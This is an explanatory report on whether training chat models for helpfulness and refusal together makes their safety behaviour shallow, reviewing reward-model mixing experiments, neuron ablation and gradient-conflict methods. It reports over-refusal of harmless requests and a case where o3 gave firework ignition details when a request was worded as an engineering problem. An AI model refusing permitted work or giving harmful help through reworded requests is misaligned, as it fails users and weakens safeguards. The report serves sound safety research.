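# Whether training helpfulness and refusal together makes safety behaviour shallow

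## How models are taught to help and to refuse, and what shallow means

Safety training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests or to handle them without doing harm. It follows pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers usually teach refusal alongside everything else a chat model should do, using the same kind of data and often the same numerical reward. Some researchers think this mixing makes the model's refusals shallow or entangled with its helpfulness. Refusals are shallow if they rest on a small or easily undone change, and entangled if they depend on the same internal mechanisms as helpfulness, so that changing one behaviour disturbs the other.

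That complaint conflates two questions: whether refusal in current models is shallow, and whether joint training made it so. Refusal could easily be shallow for other reasons.

### From pretrained model to chat model

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, and it rarely refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, found near-zero refusal rates in base models, while the instruction-tuned versions of the same models refused reliably.

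Instruction tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good answers written by people or stronger models, then adjust the network's weights (the stored numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. For a harmful prompt, the good answer is a refusal, and the model is trained to imitate it in the same way as any other answer.

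SFT shows the model one answer per prompt and carries no information about better and worse. Preference data supplies that: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how developers normally use such pairs. They assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

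P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two answers' scores to give the probability that a labeller prefers one to the other. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. To estimate the scores, developers build a reward model. They take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. That number combines everything the labellers cared about, so an answer that is both useful and dangerous gets only one score.

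Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy, which is the chat model in training, writes answers; the reward model scores them; an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy's weights towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × drift from the starting model

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets how much drift costs. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer that the reward model can judge accurately, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. Its strength varies a good deal in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the coefficient to 0.001 and suspected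 that they could have done without it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same objective without a reward model. The derivation that Rafailov and colleagues give starts from a known fact about the penalised objective: its best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for r gives

r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

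with π for the policy's probability and π₀ for the starting model's. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that needs only the policy, the starting model and the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as before. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the policy also writes no new answers during training. DPO removes the separate reward model, but it still mixes goals, since pairs about safety and pairs about writing style update the same weights.

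The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 is convenient to study because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data for every training stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the seven-billion-parameter version at each stage on harmful requests from two test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had another model judge the final answers.

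| Stage of Olmo 3 Instruct | Training prompts | Safety prompts | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (pretraining text) | – | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| SFT | 2,152,112 | 110,295 (5%) | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 (10%) | higher than after SFT | higher than after SFT |
| Reinforcement learning | general chat, maths, code | none listed | 3.9% | 9.8% |

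Nearly all of the improvement came during SFT, where about one prompt in twenty concerned safety. The share was twice as high in DPO, but the unsafe rate rose. Latif and colleagues took only one response per prompt from released models, so the gap between 3.0% and 3.9% is weak evidence, though the doubling on AILuminate is harder to dismiss. The stages also differ in method and in much of their data, so the table doesn't show which of these differences caused the changes.

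For the preference stage, developers often build pairs from the model's own answers. If SFT has already taught the model to refuse harmful prompts, it gives few unsafe answers to use as the rejected side of a pair. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, most harmful prompts yielded no pair for this reason.

### Where the two goals conflict

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives a mild example of a harmful prompt, in which a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A harmless prompt can use much the same vocabulary, such as one from a user who has lost the password to their own router and wants to get back in. Suppose the model has two candidate replies to each prompt, a list of working steps and a polite refusal.

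Helpfulness alone favours giving the steps in both cases. Harmlessness alone favours refusing the request about the neighbour's wifi, and provides no reason not to refuse the router request too, since a refusal can't help anyone do damage. The model should give steps for the router and refuse for the neighbour's wifi, but neither standard alone produces that behaviour. A weight change that makes the model generally more willing to explain how to get into a network would improve its response to the router request, but would also make it more likely to give steps for the neighbour's wifi.

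*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives an example in which three reward models scored a refusal and an informative answer to a request about an email. The model trained only for harmlessness scored the refusal higher, treating the request as a breach of privacy. The model trained only for helpfulness and the model trained for both scored the informative answer higher, though the model trained for both gave it a lower score than the helpfulness-only model did.

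Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two standard tests for it, XSTest and OR-Bench, which both use harmless prompts with risky-sounding words. Researchers who claim that a method deepens refusal also have to report the model's over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything would pass every test on harmful prompts.

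### What "joint" can mean

In this report, joint training means teaching a model helpfulness and refusal in the same training run, using either mixed data or a single combined reward. Papers use "joint" for several different setups, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

The loosest sense of training helpfulness and refusal together is mixing examples of both in one dataset. Olmo 3's SFT stage does this, as it includes refusals alongside maths problems and code, and it uses no reward. Preference data can also be mixed. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a single DPO run on over 100,000 pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. In the safety pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal that the SFT model produced under a special system prompt.

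A shared reward model is a stronger form of mixing. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness preferences separately. Crowdworkers with ordinary tasks picked the more helpful of two answers, while crowdworkers trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one, which then served as the rejected answer. The team trained one reward model on the mixture, which initially held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. In their later Constitutional AI work, Bai and colleagues replaced the human harmlessness labels with AI labels and kept the human helpfulness labels, but still trained a single reward model on both. The human dataset is still widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova count over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, and more than 501 public reward models trained on it.

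Developers can also score helpfulness and safety separately, then combine the scores into one reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which rates each answer to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product h × s. A refusal that offers a safe alternative can therefore get a higher reward than a bare refusal. With invented values, a dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 gets 0, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative might get 0.5. Latif and colleagues instead use a reward that depends on the type of prompt. It rises with helpfulness on benign prompts and falls with the amount of harmful assistance on harmful ones.

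Finally, a single training run can use several distinct rewards. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains one policy on harmful and harmless prompts together. On harmful prompts, one reward favours harmful content in the model's reasoning and another favours safety in its final answer, so the model practises moving from harmful reasoning to a safe answer. On harmless prompts, a helpfulness reward applies. The training is joint in that every update changes the same weights, but helpfulness and safety are scored separately.

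Showing that a shared reward model confuses the two goals would therefore count against the 2022 recipe. It would be much weaker evidence about GPT-5's recipe, which keeps the two scores separate until the last step, and it would not be direct evidence about an SFT stage that includes refusals.

### Five measures of shallowness

"Shallow" has at least as many senses as "joint". Researchers have measured five different things under that name or close to it.

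1. **Output tokens.** How much of the answer did safety training change? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment shallow if it alters the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, which is what they found in the models they tested. They compare the two models' next-token probabilities position by position along a harmful answer.
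2. **Internal directions.** While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A direction is a pattern of change in that list. If removing one direction stops a model from refusing, as experiments on the refusal direction have found in some models, then refusal is shallow in this sense.
3. **Weights.** How small a part of the network carries refusal? Researchers disable or swap individual neurons, attention heads (components that move information between tokens) or larger blocks, and watch whether refusals survive.
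4. **Durability.** How little later training removes refusal? The hardest version for developers is benign fine-tuning, further training on ordinary data with no harmful content. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes a stress test of this kind, with 10,000 general-purpose records and no safety examples, to see whether earlier safety training survives.
5. **Carry-over.** How poorly does refusal extend to requests unlike those in training? The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully.

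The carry-over measure bears most directly on whether a model has learned what makes a request harmful. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) argues that a model can detect surface markers of harm and give a stock refusal without understanding why it should refuse. In the paper's experiments, switching off neurons critical to reasoning made reasoning much worse but left refusal largely intact. This shows that a model can refuse without much reasoning, which is suggestive, but it doesn't show that refusal fails on new requests. In a plainer example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details about igniting a firework compound when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

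A model can be shallow on one of these measures and deep on another. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three base models to refuse by several methods and examined their internal components. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, plain SFT spread refusal evenly over all the components examined, which counts as deep by the weights measure. Yet the same model gave harmful answers to 44.2% of a set of unfamiliar adversarial prompts. A preference method called ORPO produced a similarly even spread, but an attack success rate of 3.4%. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it was trained on a different set of prompts, and the data may explain part of the difference. Still, the comparison shows that an even spread does not guarantee that refusal carries over to unfamiliar prompts.

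A model's refusal rate before later training also does not reliably show how durable its refusal will be. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one that finished pretraining on ordinary web text and one that finished on safety-related text. After identical SFT and DPO, the version trained on safety-related text lost less of its refusal, even though its initial refusal rate was not uniformly higher.

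Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap* and found the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in particular models and settings. They do not think it shows that all safety-trained models share one shallow structure, or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Any claim that "refusal is shallow" should therefore specify the measure and model used.

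### The claim as three links

The argument against joint training is a chain, and each link needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that training for helpfulness and training for refusal interfere, so that each makes the other less effective. Tanwar and Atanasova state this directly for reward models. In the policy, interference could appear as gradient conflict, where the weight update that improves one objective opposes the update that improves the other. Researchers can test for interference by comparing models trained on both goals with models trained on one. But interference could make a model less helpful, or make it refuse the wrong things, without making its safety behaviour shallower.

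The interference must also cause the shallowness. It may do so because a broad change to the model would damage its helpfulness, so joint training makes only the smallest change that produces a refusal. But other pressures also favour small changes. The drift penalty in reinforcement learning penalises any movement away from the starting model, whether or not helpfulness data is present, and a refusal is a short, stereotyped reply that may not need a large change. To support this link, an experiment has to vary the amount of interference, hold those other pressures fixed, and find that a named measure of depth changes with the interference.

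The last step in the argument is that separate training would make refusal deeper. "Separate" might mean separate rewards, separate stages or separate weights, and a fair test gives each arrangement the same safety data and the same amount of training. Without those controls, separate training could deepen refusal simply by giving safety more data. Developers would still have good reason to adopt it, but they wouldn't learn whether mixing had caused the problem. If a model trained on refusals alone is just as shallow, interference cannot be the main explanation, because that model had no helpfulness objective to interfere.

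## One reward model for two kinds of preference

A reward model has to put helpfulness and harm on one scale, and its training loss treats both kinds of judgement alike. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, give the standard form, the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one labelled pair is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where σ, as before, turns the score gap into a predicted preference. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs.

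| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted preference for the chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher than the other, and large when it scores much lower. The size of the loss's slope is one minus the predicted preference, so a pair with a score gap of −2 produces a gradient about seven times as large as a pair with a gap of 2.

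The formula does not record whether a pair came from a worker asking for help or from one trying to provoke harm. In the wifi example, the candidate replies are a list of steps and a polite refusal. If the reward model cannot distinguish the two prompts, it must give the same gap between the replies' scores every time. If labellers favour the steps for half the prompts and the refusal for the other half, a gap of zero gives the lowest average loss, so the model gives each reply an equal chance of being preferred. If they favour the refusal for 60% of prompts, the best gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 in the refusal's favour, and the model ranks the other 40% of pairs wrongly. A model that can distinguish the prompts avoids both problems because it can score the steps far above the refusal for one prompt and far below it for the other. In this simplified picture, the goals interfere only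 to the extent that the model fails to distinguish the prompts.

### Varying the mixture

In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran the first experiments on training one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of the two kinds of comparison, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture held 42,000 comparisons, the size of their harmlessness set, so no model benefited from extra data.

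Reward models trained on only helpfulness comparisons or only harmlessness comparisons scored significantly worse than chance, which is about half the pairs, on the other kind. The rule a model learned from one dataset favoured the wrong reply in the other, because the reply that gives users what they asked for tends to win helpfulness comparisons and lose harmlessness ones.

Reward models trained on both kinds of preference data did well on both test sets. The exact proportions hardly mattered for the larger models, whose average accuracy across the two sets rose steeply when the mixture included a little of the second kind and then stayed nearly flat as its share grew. The smaller models' average accuracy peaked distinctly near an even mixture.

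A second experiment kept the data fixed and changed how much each kind counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

The team tried λ at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 because the full dataset had more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness ones. Setting λ to 2 or 3 gave better average accuracy than setting it to 1. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model.

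Bai and colleagues suggested that the reward model may in effect classify the prompt first, then score the response by the standard that fits that kind of prompt. Mixing the two kinds of preference would then harm larger models less, because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. This is the same explanation as in the wifi example. They offered it as an interpretation and did not look for a classifying step inside the reward models.

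Another of their experiments gives it some indirect support. They tried to pick out prompts from the harmlessness set by measuring how far each prompt's activations in a language model lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. With no harmful examples to learn from, the best layer of the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Ten harmful examples raised that score to 0.94, but they also brought the 13-million-parameter model to 0.86, so even a tiny network represents the distinction crudely. Telling which dataset a prompt came from is also easier than telling a harmful request from an innocent one with the same vocabulary, and a good reward model needs to do the second.

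Some developers have built reward models that score different qualities separately, then combine the scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A gating network then uses the prompt to set each score's weight in the final number. Safe RLHF goes further and trains separate models for helpfulness and harm.

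Several skills can sometimes share one output without trouble. When Bai and colleagues mixed their data with comparisons of article summaries, large reward models did as well on both as models trained on either alone. Good summaries and good chat answers presumably require compatible judgements, whereas the helpfulness and harmlessness labels often favour opposite replies. The conflict therefore depends partly on the dataset, and *Hummer* (2024) proposes a statistic for measuring how much the objectives in a preference dataset compete. Anthropic's harmlessness labels may have added to the conflict, since they taught models what to avoid but gave little guidance on what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues partly blamed this for the tension they saw, including some over-cautious chat models.

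### Fifty-four small reward models

In 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova made a more detailed comparison using the same dataset. They took six small language models, three SmolLM2 models (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters) and three sizes of GPT-2. From each they trained one reward model on the helpfulness pairs, one on the harmlessness pairs, and one on both. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 54 reward models. The mixed models' training data included everything used to train the two specialised models, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the mixed models' weaknesses.

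They then ran all 54 on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks, 17 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness. In most of these a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. To see how much of the specialists' ability survived mixing, they defined a measure called behavioural retention:

retention = (items that the mixed model and at least one specialist get right) / (items that at least one specialist gets right)

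A value of 1 would mean that the mixed model gets everything right that either specialist gets right. The average was 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the tasks, averaged over the six language models, with retention in the last column.

| Task | Helpfulness-only | Harmlessness-only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
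| XSTest, safe prompts that sound risky | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 | 0.68 |
| XSTest, prompts to refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 0.86 |
| Offensive requests | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 | 0.87 |
| Dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 | 0.43 |
| Do Not Answer | 11.2 | 88.7 | 31.2 | 0.33 |
| AlpacaEval Hard (ordinary instructions) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 | 0.96 |
| LLMBar Neighbor (wrong answers that look good) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.24 |

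Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixing preserves coarse behaviour but not finer judgement. Retention is high for refusing offensive requests and following ordinary instructions. Most of the low values come from tasks where a fluent answer contains an error, drifts off topic or answers a slightly different question. If they are right, this would strengthen the case against joint training, because a reward model that keeps only blunt rules can teach a policy only blunt refusals. The split is not clean, though, because retention is also low on the sets of dangerous requests and Do Not Answer questions, which test plain refusal.

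Where the mixed model still ranked two answers correctly, its scores were also weaker, clustering closer to zero than the specialists' did. Bai and colleagues had found a similar but milder effect. Their mixed models were slightly under-confident, meaning that at a given score gap, the higher-scoring answer was right more often than the formula predicts.

When the gap is smaller, reinforcement learning favours the better answer less strongly. With the drift penalty β set to 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e^gap, which is 7.4 for a gap of 2 and 1.6 for a gap of 0.5. If every gap shrinks by the same factor, however, a developer can restore the effect by lowering β. Some algorithms make a similar correction automatically, including the one in Wang and colleagues' pipeline, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards. Smaller gaps do lasting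 damage only if they shrink more for some prompts than for others, or relative to the noise in the scores. Tanwar and Atanasova studied the reward model but trained no policies, so their results don't show whether a chat model would have inherited any of these weaknesses.

### What retention shows without interference

The retention figures make joint training look worse than it is, because the measure compares the mixed model with two specialists at once. If the specialists disagree on every pair in a two-answer test, one of them is right each time, so the denominator covers the whole test and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. Any model that makes mistakes then scores below 1, whether or not its objectives interfere. Similarly, if all three models guessed at random, the two specialists would between them get 75% of pairs right, and the mixed model would retain half of those.

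The real specialists disagree almost completely on several tasks. On LLMBar Neighbor the harmlessness-only models got 74% and the helpfulness-only models 23%, so at least one kind could be right on up to 98% of the test. A mixed model that gave exactly the same answers as the helpfulness-only models would have a retention between 0.24 and 0.32, depending on how much the specialists' correct answers overlap. The actual retention was 0.24, so the low figure mostly reflects that the mixed models were about as accurate here as the helpfulness-only ones (21% against 23%).

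It is also unclear whether the harmlessness-only models had a skill to lose. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute their success on LLMBar to greater robustness against misleading answers. But the same models got only 18% on the easy part of AlpacaEval, which pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, so they usually scored the weaker model's answer higher. A general bias against forthcoming answers would produce both results, since the more appealing answer in LLMBar's adversarial sets is the wrong one.

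XSTest is a fairer test of whether mixing helps or hurts, because half of its prompts should be answered and the other half refused. Averaged over the two halves, the helpfulness-only models scored 51%, the harmlessness-only models 52%, and the mixed models 75%. The models trained on one kind of preference had learned to favour one type of reply almost regardless of the prompt. Compared with the harmlessness-only models, the mixed models scored 13 points lower on prompts that should be refused and 58 points higher on safe prompts. Training on both kinds of preference taught the mixed models something about which prompts should be refused that training on either kind alone did not.

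The drop on dangerous requests, from 95.8% to 41.6%, is a real loss. The helpfulness-only models got almost none of these right, so the denominator is essentially the harmlessness-only models' own accuracy. Some of that accuracy required no judgement about the request, since a model that always scores refusals higher would get 100%. But at 41.6%, the mixed models scored a harmful answer above a refusal more often than not.

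A control would make retention easier to interpret. With three seeds per model, the researchers could measure how much one helpfulness-only model retains of what the other two get right. Any shortfall would come from randomness in training, so only retention lower than in this control would be evidence of interference.

Model size matters at least as much. In the SmolLM2 family, when each model was tested on held-out pairs of the kind it trained on, the mixed models' accuracy fell short of the average of the two specialists by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The mixed models' accuracy on dangerous requests rose from 15% to 36% to 69% across those sizes. GPT-2 large breaks the pattern with a shortfall of about 6 points, though its mixed runs varied more between seeds than any others. The SmolLM2 results match the earlier experiments at Anthropic,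 where interference also shrank with size. The largest model in the 2026 study is about a thirtieth the size of the largest in the 2022 study, so the 2026 averages probably overstate the interference in the reward models that developers use. Still, at 1.7 billion parameters the mixed model was about 31 points less accurate on dangerous requests than its harmlessness-only counterpart.

### Shared neurons

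Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the networks. They ranked neurons, the units in each layer's feed-forward block, by their average activation on helpfulness or harmlessness data, and treated the top 10% as the neurons for that objective. Most of these neurons were in the later layers.

The researchers tested whether these neurons mattered by ablating them, which means setting their activations to zero. Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The researchers infer that each set of neurons promotes its own objective and inhibits the other.

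General damage would produce much the same pattern, because breaking a model that scores 99% on one two-answer task and 6% on another moves both scores towards 50%. That is largely what happened. In the harmlessness-only models, ablating the selected neurons lowered accuracy on XSTest's prompts to refuse from 98.7% to about 71% and raised it on the safe prompts from 5.8% to about 33%. Removing randomly chosen neurons had less effect, so the selected ones do account for much of the preference, but the gains on the opposite objective are weaker evidence that these neurons suppress that objective.

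The two specialists used many of the same neurons. About half of the neurons on either list appeared on both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same spread across layers. The next step was to ablate the shared neurons in the mixed models, and then those that only one specialist used.

| Neurons ablated in the mixed models | Change on harmlessness tasks (points) | Change on helpfulness tasks (points) |
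|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness-only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness-only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

At 50% overlap, the shared group is twice the size of either of the others. This explains some of the difference, but not a ratio of eight to one on harmlessness tasks. The mixed models rely heavily on neurons that both specialists use. Helpfulness and harmlessness are therefore entangled in these reward models, in the sense used here, because changing one set of neurons disturbs both.

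The objectives can rely on the same neurons without competing for them. To test for competition, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model (activation patching). They scored a task +1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with +0.09, which is close to no pattern.

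On harmlessness tasks, the same neurons can push the mixed model either way, depending on which specialist supplies the activations. The researchers take this as evidence that competition over shared neurons causes the mixed models' losses. But a reward model without interference could show the same result. If a group of its neurons encoded the value of refusing the current prompt, activations from a model that nearly always favours refusals would raise that value, and activations from one that hardly ever does would lower it. Patching shows where the opposed preferences are represented. To show that sharing neurons causes the losses, an experiment would have to reduce the overlap and check whether the mixed model's accuracy improves.

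### Larger reward models

Reward models of a more practical size also show signs of a trade-off. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios drawn from real users' prompts, with answers graded by GPT-4. In its harder format, best-of-N, a reward model passes an item only if it ranks the best answer above every worse one. The researchers ranked the ten best overall reward models separately on each goal and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. For example, Starling-RM-34B passed 67% of the harmlessness items and 60% of the helpfulness items, while Eurus-RM-7B passed 54% and 68%. The researchers concluded that a reward model can hardly be competitive on both goals.

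That conclusion depends on the choice of ten models. Across all 19 models in the results, the two best-of-N scores rise together, with a correlation of about +0.78. Selecting the models with the highest overall scores tends to create a trade-off among the models selected, because a model that is mediocre on one goal is included only if it is strong on the other. With only ten models, a rank correlation would also have to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level.

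Six of the top ten are generative models that compare answers in writing, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only four output a score in the way this section has described. Zhou and colleagues note that generative models sometimes gave a neutral verdict on harmlessness items because of their own safety policies. That would lower their harmlessness scores even without any conflict in how they learned preferences. ArmoRM, which has a built-in gate that weighs objectives by prompt, was just outside the top ten. It passed 64% of the helpfulness items and 50% of the harmlessness items, so the gate did not ensure balanced judgement.

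Newer reward models score much higher than those on both goals. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on a mixture of 26 million preference pairs, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. The table compares some of them with an older Skywork model on RMB's best-of-N items.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, Llama 3.1 8B | 80,000 | 60.5 | 56.8 |
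| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with corrected pairs added | over 26 million | 86.2 | 86.6 |

The first and fourth rows give the most informative comparison, since both models were built from the same eight-billion-parameter language model. More and better data raised helpfulness by 22 points and harmlessness by 26. Quality mattered as much as quantity, since adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in an earlier version of the project brought almost no gain. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which is smaller than the largest one in the 2026 study, beat the older eight-billion-parameter model on both goals.

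Wang and colleagues trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs drawn from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Larger models were steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors, but did not consistently improve on tests of subjective preference. The researchers suspect that some of those tests reward style, such as longer answers, while the larger models' scores depend less on style.

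The Skywork results show that one score can serve both goals well. They do not show that interference has gone, because Liu and colleagues trained no single-goal models for comparison. A harmlessness-only model trained on the relevant part of the same 26 million pairs might score 83% on harmlessness, or it might score 95%. Only the second result would mean that mixing still substantially reduces performance at this scale.

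## Conflicting updates and the easy score for refusing

Even if the reward model judged both goals perfectly, helpfulness and refusal could still conflict because they share the chat model's weights, so an update for one also changes weights that the other relies on. A simpler possibility is that refusing is easier to learn than helping, and the model stops learning once it finds a refusal that scores well. Either mechanism can make a model refuse clumsily, but they require different remedies.

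### Two updates to one set of weights

For each goal, training computes a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights the opposite way. Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks, studied clashes between gradients before chat models became common. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite. The two updates have the same cosine as the two gradients, because each update is its gradient reversed.

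Suppose a model has only two weights, the helpfulness update is (1, 0) and the safety update is (−0.6, 0.8). Both updates have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6. They conflict because the safety update undoes part of the helpfulness update's change to the first weight. Their sum, (0.4, 0.8), still improves both goals. For a small step, a goal's gain is the dot product of the step with that goal's own update. Helpfulness gains 0.4, and safety gains 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each would have gained 1 if the model had followed its update alone, so the conflict slows progress on both goals but doesn't reverse it.

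The sizes of the updates matter as well as the angle. If the safety update is three times as long, (−1.8, 2.4), the sum is (−0.8, 2.4) and helpfulness gets worse. At a cosine of −0.6, the task with the shorter update gets worse once the other update is more than about 1.7 times as long. Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They expect damage when conflict coincides with a large difference in size and with high curvature, meaning that the slope changes a lot within a single step. The step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than the gradients predicted.

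Their remedy, PCGrad, leaves gradients alone unless they conflict. If they do, it removes from each one the part that points against the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and likewise for g₂. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a one-sided version to protect a model's reasoning during safety training. They project only the safety gradient and leave the reasoning gradient whole. The table applies each rule to the example, with helpfulness in the place of reasoning.

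| Rule | Combined update | Helpfulness gain | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Project both (PCGrad) | (0.64, 1.28) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Project safety only | (1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.04 |

When the two updates are the same length, PCGrad moves in the same direction as the plain sum but takes a step 1.6 times as long, which a higher learning rate would also do. When the lengths are unequal, PCGrad also changes the direction. With the tripled safety update, helpfulness gains 0.64 instead of losing 0.8, and safety gains a fifth less than it would from the plain sum.

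One-sided projection protects the favoured goal completely, but here it removes almost all of the safety update. Because severe conflict can shrink the safety gradient, Sun and colleagues also select the reasoning examples that conflict with it least. Without such a precaution, a developer who used projection to protect helpfulness could get less safety learning per step than from plain mixing.

### Whether removing conflict helps

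Yu and colleagues reported gains of more than 30 percentage points on multi-task reinforcement learning problems. Two later studies cast doubt on the need for such methods. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several rivals with simply adding the losses, on image-labelling tasks and a reinforcement learning benchmark. No method consistently beat the plain sum when the sum was used with standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout or early stopping. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods may work partly by reducing overfitting. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reported that a weighted sum with well-chosen weights did as well as the specialised methods on language and vision tasks.

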